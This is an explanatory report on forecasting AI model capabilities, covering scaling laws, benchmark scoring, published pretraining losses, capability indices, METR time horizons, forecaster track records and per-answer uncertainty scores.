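When all ten tokens of an answer must be correct, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though accuracy per token rises steadily. A forecaster can correct for this by extrapolating the accuracy per token, which is roughly the tenth root of the score. If three models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the last, score 0.6%, 2.8% and 11%, their accuracies per token are about 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The next should be about 0.90, for a score of 35%. Extending the last rise in the raw scores would give only about 19%. The tenth root is a rough guide because real errors are not independent, since a wrong step early in a calculation usually spoils the rest.

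The reply makes some jumps easier to forecast, but they still matter. A bank account number with nine of its ten digits right is useless, so someone who needs the whole number does see a sudden improvement.

A smoother metric does not always remove the jump. Lourie and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which some improvements stayed abrupt. In sparse parity, the 40-bit puzzle described earlier, the loss starts out as flat as the accuracy, so switching from accuracy to loss shows no early progress. The two sides therefore seem to be right about different tasks. Before giving up on a forecast, it makes sense to check whether the probabilities behind the score are already changing.

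### Why the wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem. The usual way to mark a language model is to compare the probabilities it gives to the listed options and take the highest as its answer. Whether the model gets the mark depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Here are two models answering the same question, to which the correct answer is A:

| | A (right) | B | C | D | Marked |
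|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | right |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 | wrong |

Both models have a loss of 1.20 on the right answer, so no formula based on that loss alone could predict that one would pass and the other fail.

More training can lower both the loss and the score. If it raises Model 1's probability for A, the right answer, to 0.40 and its probability for B to 0.45, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model now picks B and gets the question wrong. This can happen when a model has learned enough to rule out the clearly wrong options but not enough to reject a plausible wrong one.

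Forecasting the score exactly requires predicting how the probability moves among the particular wrong options. Researchers who studied many families of models found that these probabilities fluctuate as compute grows. The pretraining loss is easier to forecast partly because it doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Over a long test, some of the fluctuations cancel out, but not if many questions have the same kind of misleading option.

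Questions also differ in difficulty, so a benchmark's average can mix several curves. If half the questions are easy and half hard, the score may rise, pause and rise again, and a single S-shape will fit badly. A clustering method presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, deals with this in four steps:

1. Test several small models on every question, and group the questions on which performance changes with scale in a similar way.
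2. Set aside the groups that show no pattern worth extrapolating.
3. Fit a curve to each of the other groups and forecast their combined score for the large model.
4. Convert that into a score for the whole benchmark, using the relation between the two in existing models.

The last step brings back the kind of conversion error found in the two-step route. It also assumes that the discarded questions, which are the most likely to produce surprises, will keep the same relation to the rest.

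### How many tasks scale smoothly

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project whose models had seemed to follow simple laws. After they transformed the loss, for example by taking its exponential, its relationship to the score was close to a straight line for only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

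The choice of text for measuring the loss mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, plotting scores against the loss on C4 made RedPajama seem the better training set, while plotting the same scores against the loss on programming code made C4 seem better. A likely reason is that training on more code lowers the loss on code without helping as much with ordinary conversation.

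They also compared ten tasks that two projects had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one project's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a smooth curve. The projects differed in several details, including the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's models showed no trend over a narrow range of losses, but the other's showed one over a wider range. So the experimental setup may have caused some of the irregular cases, and the 39% figure describes only one project's models and tasks.

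### Learning the curve from other training runs

If no simple formula fits every task, a forecaster can try to learn the shapes of the curves from past runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to do this. Its training data came from 144 public runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Each run had scores on 66 tasks at many points in training, which gave 9,504 curves.

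NeuNeu uses a model's scores from the first fifth of a run, and the probabilities the model gave to about 256,000 individual words of test text, to forecast the scores in the rest of the run. The individual probabilities contain information that the average loss does not. A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same average loss as one that gives them 0.25 and 1.0, but the second model predicts one word perfectly and the other poorly.

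NeuNeu's average error on held-out runs was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true later losses, which a real forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu also did well on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on one with a different architecture. The logistic curves' errors on these models were about four times as large as their errors on repeats of familiar runs.

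About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible method on the earlier scores, and only about 10% from the word-level probabilities. In practice, the improvement helps in choosing between runs. Given the first fifth of each of two runs, NeuNeu picked the one with the better final score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves and 50% for guessing.

NeuNeu also gives ranges by learning to predict five quantiles, the levels that the outcome should fall below 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the time. For the 90% level, the training penalty is 0.9 times the gap between outcome and prediction if the outcome is higher, and 0.1 times the gap if it is lower. If the prediction is 60%, the penalty is 1.8 for an outcome of 62% and 0.2 for an outcome of 58%. The expected penalty is lowest when the outcome has a one in ten chance of exceeding the prediction, so the model does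 best by predicting the true quantile, much as a forecaster does best under the Brier score by reporting the probability they believe.

The range between the 10% and 90% levels should contain 80% of outcomes, and it contained 77.6%. That is good for a method that doesn't guarantee coverage. But this figure is an average over many tasks and many points in the same runs, so the ranges could be too narrow for some tasks and too wide for others. Hu and colleagues suggest adding conformal prediction to guarantee coverage.

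These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues tested one kind of formula on a large, mixed set of tasks, and it usually didn't fit. The direct power laws apply to popular benchmarks and a controlled training recipe. Those benchmarks may be popular partly because larger models reliably do better on them. NeuNeu forecasts the rest of a run that has already started, and the full run uses only five times the compute used by the point where the forecast begins. It is harder for a company to forecast a run 300 times larger than any before it.

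Researchers still disagree about whether the irregular tasks are unpredictable or whether simple formulas just fit them poorly. Hu and colleagues blame the formulas, and their results mostly support this view. But NeuNeu's average error was 5.3 points on BoolQ and only 0.5 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, so some tasks remain much harder to forecast even with a flexible method. Applying the direct power law to all 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined would be a fairer test than comparing results from different benchmarks. Until someone does that, it is safest to rely on a benchmark's curve only after checking it on held-out larger models, as with a loss forecast.

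### Which abilities appeared at which loss

Until late 2026, outsiders could test these ideas only on fairly small open models, because the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret. That changed in November with OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of held-out text. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, there are 13 models and the text comes from OpenAI's own code. Pachocki matched some of the losses with abilities:

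| Loss | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | recent models | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and that groundbreaking results began after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

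These differences in loss are small. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. That probability rises to 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. We could not tell from these percentages that the last model could solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the post, goes further and says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs, but it could not tell from that forecast what the model would be able to do.

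Task performance is hard to predict from loss partly because a large gain in one ability may barely change the average loss. If one token in a thousand depends on a hard step of reasoning, and a new model raises the probability of getting those tokens right from 1% to 50%, the loss on each of them falls by 3.9 but the average loss falls by only 0.0039. Repeated runs can easily differ by more than that, and slightly better guesses about punctuation could produce the same fall. Researchers therefore have to test for specific abilities, because the average loss can't show which ones a model has gained.

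No model with a loss of 0.76 existed when GPT-4 came out, so nobody could fit a curve to the performance of such models on tasks. Some abilities also appear only when people find the right way to use a model. GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, but the reasoning models built on that ability came later, after further training.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. The warning is sensible, but it is weak as a forecast. Nobody will be able to score it, because it names no event that could fail to happen and gives no probability.

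Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical results were real but questions how much the loss had to do with them. Everything about the models was improving over the same period, so the timing alone does not show that the lower loss caused the results. The held-out text is also small, and the curve may not account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This could matter a good deal, because the loss per token depends on how the text is split. If the total loss on a text is 100, a tokenizer that splits it into 110 tokens gives a loss per token of 0.91, while one that splits it into 100 gives 1.00, even though the model predicts the text equally well. Measuring the loss per byte of text avoids this problem.

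### Equal losses, very different abilities

Anthropic's response came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the losses of the Claude models and compared both companies' losses with scores on a general scale of ability. The scale is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These are some of the figures, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

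| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. The main difference was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI used it on a large scale to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. The pretraining loss describes the model before that stage, so it doesn't reflect the gain.

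A forecast based only on loss would have been far too low for o3. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not have the reasoning training that o1 and o3 had. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the score rose by 10 points as the loss fell by 0.028. A straight line through those two models predicts a score of 127.7 at o3's loss. The actual score was 149, so the forecast would have missed by 21 points, about twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

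Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A good pretrained model will usually have at least a certain level of capability, but later training can add much more. The lower bound is only a tendency because it depends on competent post-training.

Loss remained a useful guide to performance among more recent models. 机器之心 reports the losses and scores of seven Claude models from 2026, including three that Anthropic has not released. The losses run from 0.250 to 0.225 and the scores from 169.9 to 186.3, with a correlation of −0.95. On average, the score rose by about 5.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss. But both measures improved month by month, and post-training presumably did too, which is the difficulty Mowshowitz raised. An internal model from August was an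 exception to the pattern, with a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

The two companies disagree more about what to do with these facts than about the facts themselves. Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. He also acknowledged, in a list of the measure's weaknesses reported in Mint's *Explained* (2026), that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It would also give companies a reason to make the loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, which need not harm the finished product. Such a rule could weaken the relation between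 loss and ability that forecasters rely on.

The relation between loss and task performance may also vary because models differ in how well they use a long output. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this hypothesis from researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is meant to explain why loss has fallen faster in 2026 without a matching change in general capability scores. A model that makes good use of thousands of tokens of reasoning can score higher than a model that has a lower pretraining loss but uses those tokens less well. METR presents this as a possible explanation in an unfinished research note.

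### Forecasting through reinforcement learning

To predict a finished model, a forecaster therefore needs a second forecast that starts where pretraining ends. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning also improves models in a regular way. OpenAI reports in *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* that during o3's development, more compute for reinforcement learning led to better performance, as it had in pretraining. OpenAI had by then increased both the training compute for this stage and the amount of reasoning per answer tenfold. However, this trend does not yet give forecasters a formula with a known error.

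In October 2025 Devvrit Khatri and coauthors proposed such a formula. They measured the share of problems solved and fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, R_max the ceiling, C the compute spent on this stage, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. Khatri and coauthors fitted the curve to the first half of a run that took 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half followed the forecast closely. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result doesn't show how well the formula predicts performance on other kinds of task.

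Doubling the compute is also a short extrapolation. The ceiling is hard to estimate early in a run, for the same reason that the floor of a loss curve is. For example, suppose two performance curves both start at 30% and have a steepness of 0.8. One has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its halfway point at 10,000 units of compute, while the other has a ceiling of 90% and reaches its halfway point at 16,600.

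| Compute | Score with ceiling of 70% | Score with ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| 10,000 | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| 100,000 | 64.5% | 78.5% |

An ordinary test could not tell the two apart at 1,000 units, but they differ by 14 points at 100,000. A calibrated range forecast early in the run would have to include both scores, while a forecaster who waited until 10,000 units could probably rule one of them out.

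Forecasting a larger model's score requires another extrapolation, because the starting score, the ceiling and the steepness may all change with the pretrained model. One approach is to apply the same reinforcement learning to several smaller pretrained models, fit a curve to each and see how the curve's constants change as the pretraining loss falls. The recipe also has to stay fixed here, because a new set of training problems or a better way of marking answers can raise the ceiling. For example, GPT-4o's scores did not indicate how much o1's training would add.

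The forecast also has to specify the test conditions. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time. A limit on the length of the reasoning can also affect the score. If a company allows more attempts or longer reasoning after making its forecast, the score may exceed the forecast even though the model is no better than expected.

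## Forecasting the next generation of models

Most people who forecast AI progress can't train a series of small models of increasing size or see a company's training losses. They work from benchmark scores, release dates and, for some models, estimates of training compute. The models come from many companies with different training recipes, so a single curve of score against compute fits them badly.

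### Skills that different models share

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, split the problem in two. They assumed that success on a hard task depends on a few general skills, and that each family of models (one recipe at several sizes) converts compute into those skills with its own efficiency. For a single skill S, compute C and a chance of success p,

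S = θ × log C + ν

log(p/(1 − p)) = β × S + α

θ and ν differ between families, while β and α depend only on the task. Suppose S is log₁₀C − 22 for family A and log₁₀C − 21.5 for family B, and a task has β = 2 and α = −3. At 10²³ FLOP, A's model succeeds 27% of the time and B's 50%. The two families follow different curves on a plot against compute but the same curve on a plot against S, so a forecaster can use both to learn how the task scales.

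To find the skills, Ruan and colleagues collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted averages of those scores that captured most of the differences between models. One average, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

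"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted a formula to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and forecast the scores of 30 larger ones. On several tasks that other researchers had called emergent, these forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone. The formulas, published in May 2024, also gave good results when tested that September on 20 newer models. The evidence on agents is thinner. The formula predicted GPT-4's scores well from those of much weaker models, but that test covered only the top 10% of models, which is very few cases.

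The formula can convert a new model's scores on simple benchmarks into a forecast for harder tasks. Before the model exists, there are no scores to convert, so the forecaster has to guess its compute and its family's efficiency, and a new training recipe can change that efficiency.

Ruan and colleagues gave single numbers. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, added ranges. Their model has four skills: mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. Each skill depends on the model's size, its training data and a hidden level shared by the whole family. They construct a 95% prediction interval in four steps:

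1. Draw a plausible set of fitted constants, allowing for the error in estimating them.
2. Draw a plausible hidden level for the family, given the scores of its other members.
3. Calculate the new model's expected score and draw an actual score from the scatter around it.
4. Repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the scores.

They fitted the model to 285 language models and tested it on about ten others, including the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2. The data already included smaller models from the Qwen 2 family. Nearly all the intervals contained the real scores. Most of their width came from the scatter in step 3 rather than from errors in the constants, so adding more models to the data would not narrow them much. A completely new family would have no smaller models to use in step 2, so its intervals would have to be wider.

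### What a given amount of compute can achieve

A company planning a training run may care less about average performance than about what a good team could achieve with the same compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this from thousands of post-trained models. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below at any given amount of compute. The fit uses the same kind of lopsided penalty as NeuNeu's quantiles, with weights of 0.98 and 0.02.

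At 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.7 times Chinchilla's compute, the attainable scores were 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

To test whether the curves last, Zhang and colleagues sorted models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three and checked it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a curve that was far too high would have at most 100% of models below it and so would also pass. They also reported the lopsided penalty, which does count against such a curve. The test stayed within the range of compute already in the data, so it checked whether the curves hold over time but not whether they extrapolate to larger models.

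The forecasts failed mainly on mathematics, because newer models kept scoring above the old curve. In a related analysis, the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of the data. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Forecasting from compute alone therefore seems safest for knowledge and least safe for skills that new training methods are quickly improving.

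### Many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks wear out. Once the best models score close to 100%, a test can't distinguish between them, and the next test may be so hard that older models score nothing. Epoch AI, a research institute, gets round this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which borrows a method from exam design called item response theory. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

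score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how quickly scores rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 62% on a benchmark of difficulty 145 and 18% on one of difficulty 165. A model with a capability of 155 scores 73% and 27% on the same two benchmarks. In practice only the scores are known, and a computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce them. Two models can be compared even if they don't share a benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

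The numbers have no natural zero or unit, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Successive models' scores are often too close to tell the models apart. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, a score of 155.1 (interval 153.0 to 157.2), and GPT-5.3 Codex, released two months later, 156.2 (interval 153.7 to 159.7). Trends over several years are much clearer. In Epoch AI's analysis, growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models. But when Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability, it found none in the one based on a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning may have concentrated on other kinds of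 task.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier for most people to interpret than an index score of 156. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's creators, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 50 minutes. This refers to human working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

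METR runs each model on many tasks and, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, fits a logistic curve to its success rates. The curve has the form

odds of success = (h/t)^k

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1.15, doubling the length of a task divides the odds by about 2.2. A model with a 50% horizon of 5 hours would then have an 80% horizon of only about 1.5 hours.

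*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a 45-fold rise in 29 months, or a doubling about every 5.3 months.

In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR was running out of tasks the model couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's task set had only 19 tasks longer than 8 hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. For many of the long tasks, METR had also estimated how long humans would take instead of measuring it.

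A made-up set of 155 tasks shows the effect. It has 20 tasks at each of seven lengths from about 4 minutes to 4 hours, doubling each time, plus 10 tasks of 8 hours and 5 of 16 hours. With k at 1.15, the usual approximation for a logistic fit gives these ranges:

| True horizon | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.7 to 1.4 hours |
| 12 hours | 5 to 27 hours |
| 24 hours | 7 to 86 hours |

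Tasks that a model almost always solves contain little information about where it starts to fail. When a model's horizon is 1 hour, the task set has many tasks shorter and longer than that. When the horizon is 24 hours, the set has no tasks longer than the horizon, so the fit has to extrapolate, and a small error in k greatly changes the estimated horizon.

This uncertainty carries over into forecasts. Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 wanted to predict the horizon for December and considered doubling times between 4 and 7 months plausible. The forecast would range from 14 hours, if the horizon started at 5.3 hours and doubled every 7 months, to 373 hours, if it started at 66 hours and doubled every 4 months. Uncertainty about the growth rate widens that range by a factor of 2, while uncertainty about the existing model's horizon widens it by a factor of 12. Testing the existing model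 on longer tasks would therefore have improved the forecast more than a better theory of the trend.

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, 2026) gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model from early 2026. Most newer figures are converted from capability indices. About five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model ten points above Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about 16 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate is an extrapolation that nobody has confirmed with enough tasks of that length.

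### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam mainly objects that these horizons greatly overstate what models can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for AI on internal company tasks. Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons converted from index scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, or roughly 9 and 6 hours.

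METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer can score all of them, none involves interacting with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin adds that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group.

Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for skilled programmers in general, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. A tenfold correction would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about 3-fold, which is less than two doublings. At one doubling every six months, real work would be about ten months behind the benchmark instead of two and a half years.

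An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of requests fail because they are ambiguous or impossible. The model then has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon 3.3 times shorter if k is 1.15. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for such failures, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark forecasts implied. But staff may have given better models harder work, which would hold down their success rate even as they improved. Without a fixed set of real tasks, it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown this explains.

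A time horizon can also understate what a model can do. Cotra points to agents that have built a web browser and a C compiler, which are precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. A horizon therefore describes a model's performance on a particular kind of task, and a forecast of "100 hours" is too vague to score unless it names the tasks.

### When a trend bends

Forecasts of horizons and index scores usually extend a line through time. This can fail badly, as OpenAI's pretraining losses show. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses the company published in November 2026. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

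Ten months after the break, the old line would have predicted a fall in loss of 0.018, compared with 0.130 on the new line, so its forecast of the loss would have been too high by 0.112. At the old rate, a fall of 0.130 takes almost six years. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach 0.70 in under five months at the new rate, but in nearly three years at the old one.

A law in compute is better evidence than a trend in time because compute is one of the causes of lower loss, while the date is only a proxy for compute, data, research and spending, all of which can change pace. Suppose a model's loss is 0.5 + 0.4 × C^(−0.1), where compute C starts at 1. The loss falls by 0.027 if compute doubles in a year, and by 0.082 if it grows tenfold. The second drop is about three times as large although the law hasn't changed, and a forecaster who knew the company's plans would have expected it. Engineers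 can also test a law in compute by fitting it to their smaller runs and checking its predictions against the larger ones, but they can't test a trend in time by repeating a year with a different budget.

Outsiders rarely know those plans, so they argue about the cause afterwards. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI attributes the steeper fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. If that is right, some of the fall was catching up, and the new rate may not last. The loss curve is also consistent with AI speeding up the research, in which case the rate could hold or rise.

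METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, and thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's scores had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

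A forecaster doesn't have to settle these arguments to give a sensible range. A central 90% range leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, so anyone who had put the chance of a break like OpenAI's above 5% should have included it in the range, even if they expected the old trend to continue.

### How forecasters have done

In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had raised that slightly in case progress was speeding up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

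If the January forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave horizons over 100 hours only about a 1% chance. Such a large revision in less than two months suggests that the original range was too narrow, though it doesn't prove that the new guess was better. If Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is right and refers to 50% success, the original range may still contain the answer. Cotra also doubted that METR could make enough long tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year, so it may never be possible to score the forecast reliably.

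Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed a wider set of forecasts in October. They came from AI researchers, company leaders, Todd himself and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on geopolitical questions).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
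| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| When AI would solve a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

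According to Todd, superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. Events moved at 70% to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many people had considered extreme.

Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts of slow progress. One was assuming a pace halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The other was thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the odds of success, and the same improvement from 10% leads to about 20%, rather than the 12% that adding two percentage points would give. Item response theory includes this pattern, which is a good reason to extrapolate on its scale rather than on raw scores.

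These misses are weaker evidence than they look because they share a cause. As with the coin drawn from a bag, one wrong belief about the pace of progress affects every question, so a forecaster could be well calibrated over several decades and still miss nearly everything in one unusually fast year. Todd also chose the questions after the outcomes were known. Some slow forecasts were right. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high.

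Developers have more information than any of these forecasters, and some have agreed to make their own forecasts. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the code doesn't require either, so a company could still give a single date.

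## Scoring the uncertainty of a single answer

Knowing that a model is right 90% of the time doesn't tell us which of its answers are wrong. An uncertainty score assigns each answer a number, which should tend to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

Researchers usually judge these scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones.

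AUROC measures discrimination but not calibration, and it doesn't depend on how common errors are. At an AUROC of about 0.83, a threshold might flag 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, that threshold flags 35 of them along with 190 right answers, so most of the flags are false alarms.

The main methods need different kinds of access and different amounts of computation:

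| Score | What it measures | Access | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | how probable the model found its own wording | token probabilities | almost none |
| Sample agreement | how well repeated answers match | text only | several more answers, plus comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | how far repeated answers spread over different meanings | text, and token probabilities in one version | several more answers, plus comparisons |
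| Probe | whether the network's internal values resemble those behind right answers | internal values | almost none, after training on marked answers |
| Bayesian methods | how much plausible versions of the network disagree | parameters | a pass through each version, after extra training or fitting |

### Token probabilities

The score that takes the least computation is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. A low product means high uncertainty, but long answers get low products whatever their quality. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12. Taking the geometric mean instead gives 0.9 for both. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the geometric mean reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove it. Length may also be related to correctness, so a score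 that mostly measures length can appear to detect errors.

The score also depends on wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability between them, so each can look doubtful even when the model gives no other city. Many users can't calculate the score at all, because most leading models don't consistently provide token probabilities (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*).

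### Semantic entropy

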